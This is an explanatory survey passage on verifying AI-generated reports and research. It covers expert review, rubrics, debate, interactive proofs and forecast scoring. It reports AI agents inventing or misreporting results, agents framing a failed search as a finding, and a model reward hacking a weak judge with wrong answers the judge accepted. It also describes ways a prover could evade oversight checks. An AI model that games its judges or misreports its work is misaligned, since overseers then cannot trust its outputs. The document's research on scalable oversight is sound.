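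*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) groups subjects by how a computer can verify answers. A computer can compare mathematical answers symbolically, run code, and put engineering designs through a solver, but it has to compare healthcare answers by meaning. But a single document usually mixes several kinds of claim, so sorting individual claims this way is more useful than sorting subjects.

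Suppose an AI system writes a report for a city council that is deciding whether to make buses free for under-18s. The city has tried this in one district for a year, and the report recommends extending it.

| Claim in the report | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s in the district now make 5,700 trips a day, up 14% from 5,000 | Recompute it from the ticket records | Whether the records are complete |
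| A study of another city found that ridership stayed higher for three years | Find the study and read the passage | Whether the study was sound, and whether others disagree |
| A citywide scheme would add 9,000 trips a day within a year | Record the forecast and count trips after a year | Everything until then |
| Free fares caused the increase in the district | Ask people who know how to judge such evidence | Experts may disagree |
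| The extra trips are worth the cost | The council decides | Other councillors may weigh the costs differently |

Sentences often need to be split into separate claims before anyone can sort them. "Free fares raised ridership by 14%" contains a figure and a claim about its cause. A program can confirm the figure, but that doesn't establish the cause, because the rise may have come from a new school in the district.

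The next step is to find which claims the recommendation depends on. The recommendation may still hold if the report misquotes the study of the other city, but it probably doesn't if free fares didn't cause the increase.

Sorting also can't reveal what the report leaves out. If morning buses in the district were already full and the report omits this, there is no claim about it to check. As a precaution, someone who knows the subject can list what a good report should cover before reading this one.

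### What such checks miss

A report can pass every check of its figures and citations and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer. The reviewers had spent months on the question, and the agent couldn't look up their findings.

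The study used two papers, one on how well developers can control a language model's persona and the other on detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it before the final draft. Someone who recomputed the figures would probably have found little wrong.

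The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Their main objections concerned choices and inferences. In the paper on tables, the agent tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that the model contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the traits studied appeared hand-picked.

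AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. A separate agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and it usually gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents that wrote the papers responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and the study can't show whether this one would accept good research.

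Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw much the same failures.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers, with records for reproducing them. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but low on novelty. Nobody compared those ratings with human decisions, so they are weak evidence that the papers are good or bad.

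### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Expert review is the obvious way to judge what the other checks miss, but it is slow. Each review in the study by Kirgis and colleagues took days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

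A team can save expert time by having two or more critics judge every case and sending experts only those on which the critics disagree or abstain. Some evidence supports this, as Gorbett and Jana found that a different answer from a second model was a useful warning of an error.

The main objection to using disagreement between critics to choose cases for expert review is that critics often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a decision model called Jev with ordinary language models at grading work against written criteria. In 82 of the 83 cases it examined where Jev was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. An expert who reviewed only the cases where Jev disagreed with that median would have seen just one of the 83.

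Experts also need to review a random sample of the cases on which the critics agree. Suppose two critics judge 1,000 reports, both accept 700, and 5% of those 700 are defective. If experts reviewed only the disagreements, they would never see those 35 defective reports. A random sample of 40 accepted reports would contain two of them on average, which is enough for the team to learn that they exist but too few to measure the defect rate precisely.

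### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain and have a critic check answers against those criteria. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer asks about blood thinners before recommending ibuprofen. The expert writes the criteria once per question, and a critic can then mark any number of answers. Unlike with the generated rubrics described earlier, a person who knows the subject decides what matters.

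Criteria of this kind can also improve the answers themselves. Giannone and colleagues gave one copy of a model guidance such as expert criteria, then used that copy to steer another copy's answers to difficult health questions, which improved results by up to 26.5%. This shows that models can meet criteria they are given, which is useful only if the criteria cover what patients need.

A rubric can't cover everything, and working through one may draw a critic's attention away from problems it omits. Liu and Gao saw signs of this in a small preliminary test. They asked a model to audit 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without help and 11 when given a static analyser's facts. When Liu and Gao turned those facts into a checklist, the model judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it called more functions safe after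 completing the list. An expert rubric should therefore probably end by asking for any serious problem the other criteria missed, though none of these studies tested this.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't solve the problem could still pick the right side. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

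The first encouraging results came from debates about a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate between people than with consultancy, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with language models as debaters. In both studies, debaters could quote parts of the text to the judge. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran experiments in 2024 without a hidden text to quote from, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of these comparisons also favored debate because they made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time.

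*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was right. The judge was scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

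In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked the solution less often once they had the critic's speech, and tended to accept its claims as evidence. Both problems occurred in the same pairings, so their effects can't be separated. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable gain, which suggests that a single independent critique gives most of the benefit with fewer rounds.

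Debate may be more valuable in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without debate, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With debate, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

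With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when correct answers supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. But each critique had to be limited to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right.

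In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on factual claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three short turns each. The table shows how often judges chose the right claim.

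| Judge | Before the debate | After it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Claude's drop could be chance, but Gemma's is too large to be chance. People's accuracy did not improve after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate corrected some of the human judges' mistaken beliefs, but they were still wrong about two times in five. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

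The strongest objection to debate is that it depends on the judge being able to check what the debaters argue. A dishonest debater may build a long argument whose flaw is too hard for the other debater to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters still choose which true evidence to present and how to frame it. All these newer experiments used questions with known answers, and none tested whether debate would have exposed the weak inferences in a research report.

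### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, and accepts a claim only if the answers pass checks that a false claim would probably fail. Debate needs two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask in *How to Avoid Debate* what a verifier can do with only one model.

Suppose, for example, that an AI system classifies 10,000 customer complaints and concludes that most are about late delivery. A person could classify any one complaint but doesn't have time to classify them all. The system hands over its full list of classifications, a program confirms that most are marked as late delivery, and the person checks a random sample. If only 30% of the complaints are about late delivery, any list that shows a majority must be wrong about more than 20% of them. Twenty random checks would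 then find at least one error about 99% of the time.

If the true share is 49%, the list needs to be wrong about only a little over 1% of the complaints, and 20 checks would probably miss that. The person would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding an error. Chen and colleagues extend this kind of spot check to much more complicated computations, including ones in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Their guarantees rest on several assumptions:

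- The verifier can describe the computation it wants done, as a fixed series of steps that sometimes put a question to a person or a database.
- Those answers count as correct by definition. (Theorists call their source an oracle, which is a different use of the word from the one in software testing.)
- The result is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small share ε of the answers change. Alternatively, the source of answers has a simple algebraic form, a low-degree polynomial.
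- For some of the protocols, the prover has limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works efficiently for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

The need for a robust verdict rules out some work that looks suitable. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. One bad passage out of 2,000 makes the whole contract unacceptable, so the verdict isn't robust. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but that doesn't help much here. With five answers per passage, three wrong answers on the same passage, out of 10,000 in total, could still reverse the verdict.

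For research, the first assumption is harder to meet. A person can describe how to count complaints, but nobody can write down steps for establishing whether a research question has a good answer. The agents' papers failed on that kind of judgement. A verifier could still use an interactive proof for one part of a report, such as a large classification that a conclusion depends on.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the method more efficient by rewinding the AI prover. The verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another, so the model can't adapt one answer to the other questions. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. In a small experiment, the verifier asked roughly 76 questions to check computations that used up to 67 million answers. A simple image classifier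 supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with human judgement.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for the mistakes people make when they check claims. In its protocol, the person accepts a claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the person reading complaints wrongly fails 2% of correct classifications, a true conclusion survives 20 checks only 67% of the time.

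Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can be more reliable than one large one for the same effort, if each small check is sufficiently easier. Whether it is depends on the expertise and tiredness of the person checking, which they didn't measure. Their experiments used a second language model as the verifier, and the answers it accepted were more accurate than the rest only with some combinations of tasks and models.

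### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims can be checked later, when the outcome is known. Before then, the critic or the report's author records a probability, a date and a rule for deciding what happened. A common score for the forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Only the average over many forecasts means much, because events given a probability of 0.8 should fail to happen one time in five.

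Researchers can use real outcomes to train critics as well as to score them. Wang and colleagues did this with work from users of a coding agent, though they could trace an outcome for only a small share of it.

The most serious problem is that decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. If the council turns down free fares, nobody will learn whether they would have added 9,000 trips a day. If a doctor acts on a warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked. Deferred verdicts also come too late to inform the current decision, so they mostly help people learn whose judgement to trust next time.

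Using unpublished research partly avoids the delay. In a shadow evaluation, the reviewers already know the results of months of work on the question, but the agent can't find them. A team could do the same with its own finished but unreleased studies.

### How reliable human judges are

All these arrangements eventually rely on people, who often disagree. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

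High agreement between reviewers can also be largely due to chance. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), two reviewers checked every batch of tasks in a new benchmark and initially agreed on 93.2% of them, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.64. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 81% of batches, presumably because most were fine.

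Help from an AI system can make people less careful. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues found that asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces this tendency more than explanations do. Giving each person a smaller piece to judge doesn't always help. When Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument, the judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

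Several judges can do better than one if they vote independently. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, groups' majority votes were 62.5% accurate after members read a debate, up from 43.1% before. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion can even do harm, as tests with language models showed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority judges primed with a true belief abandoned the right answer more often than those primed with a false belief adopted it. Panels of seven that mixed different models, however, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. A team that wants its experts to confer should therefore collect their separate verdicts first.

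### Rules with evidence behind them

Most of the evidence for specific rules comes from code, databases and factual questions, where researchers could check who was right. Applying these rules to research reports is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one when the rule concerns how a critic handles evidence.

When a check gives a decisive result, that result should be applied automatically. Critics can misread such results, as some of Guo and colleagues' critics did, or miss violations that a simple rule catches, as in Im's experiment on customer-service agents. In the bus report, a program should determine whether the increase was 14%, and no critic should be able to overrule it. The program checks only that claim, however, so a correct figure is no reason to accept the whole report.

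Critics should reach their own verdict before they learn anyone else's. In the study by Brown and colleagues, false notes overturned correct verdicts, but true notes also corrected some wrong ones, so other opinions are worth keeping for a later step that compares them. However, coding agents' closing messages made no measurable difference to verdicts in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, even when the message was about a different issue.

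Assurances need to be checked separately, because a statement such as "the ticket records are complete" can lead a critic to move on without looking. Liu and Gao's separate checking step reduced this problem, but the reduction was clear for only one of two models.

Critics and people should be able to abstain. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged one of them to present its failure to find a signal as a finding. Abstention works only if judges have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. The rest were right about 56% of the time, so those should go to an expert.

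Anyone who reports how a critic performs should give both how often it accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work. In Farrag's study, asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix lowered the share of buggy programs they accepted from 1.0% to 0.8%, but raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%. With the company's policy document, Im's strongest critic caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected most of the episodes that the agent had handled correctly. False rejections can do lasting damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* documents agents that accept a false accusation and then spoil correct work. A critic of research reports therefore has to be tested on both good and bad reports, and experts have to agree on which are which.
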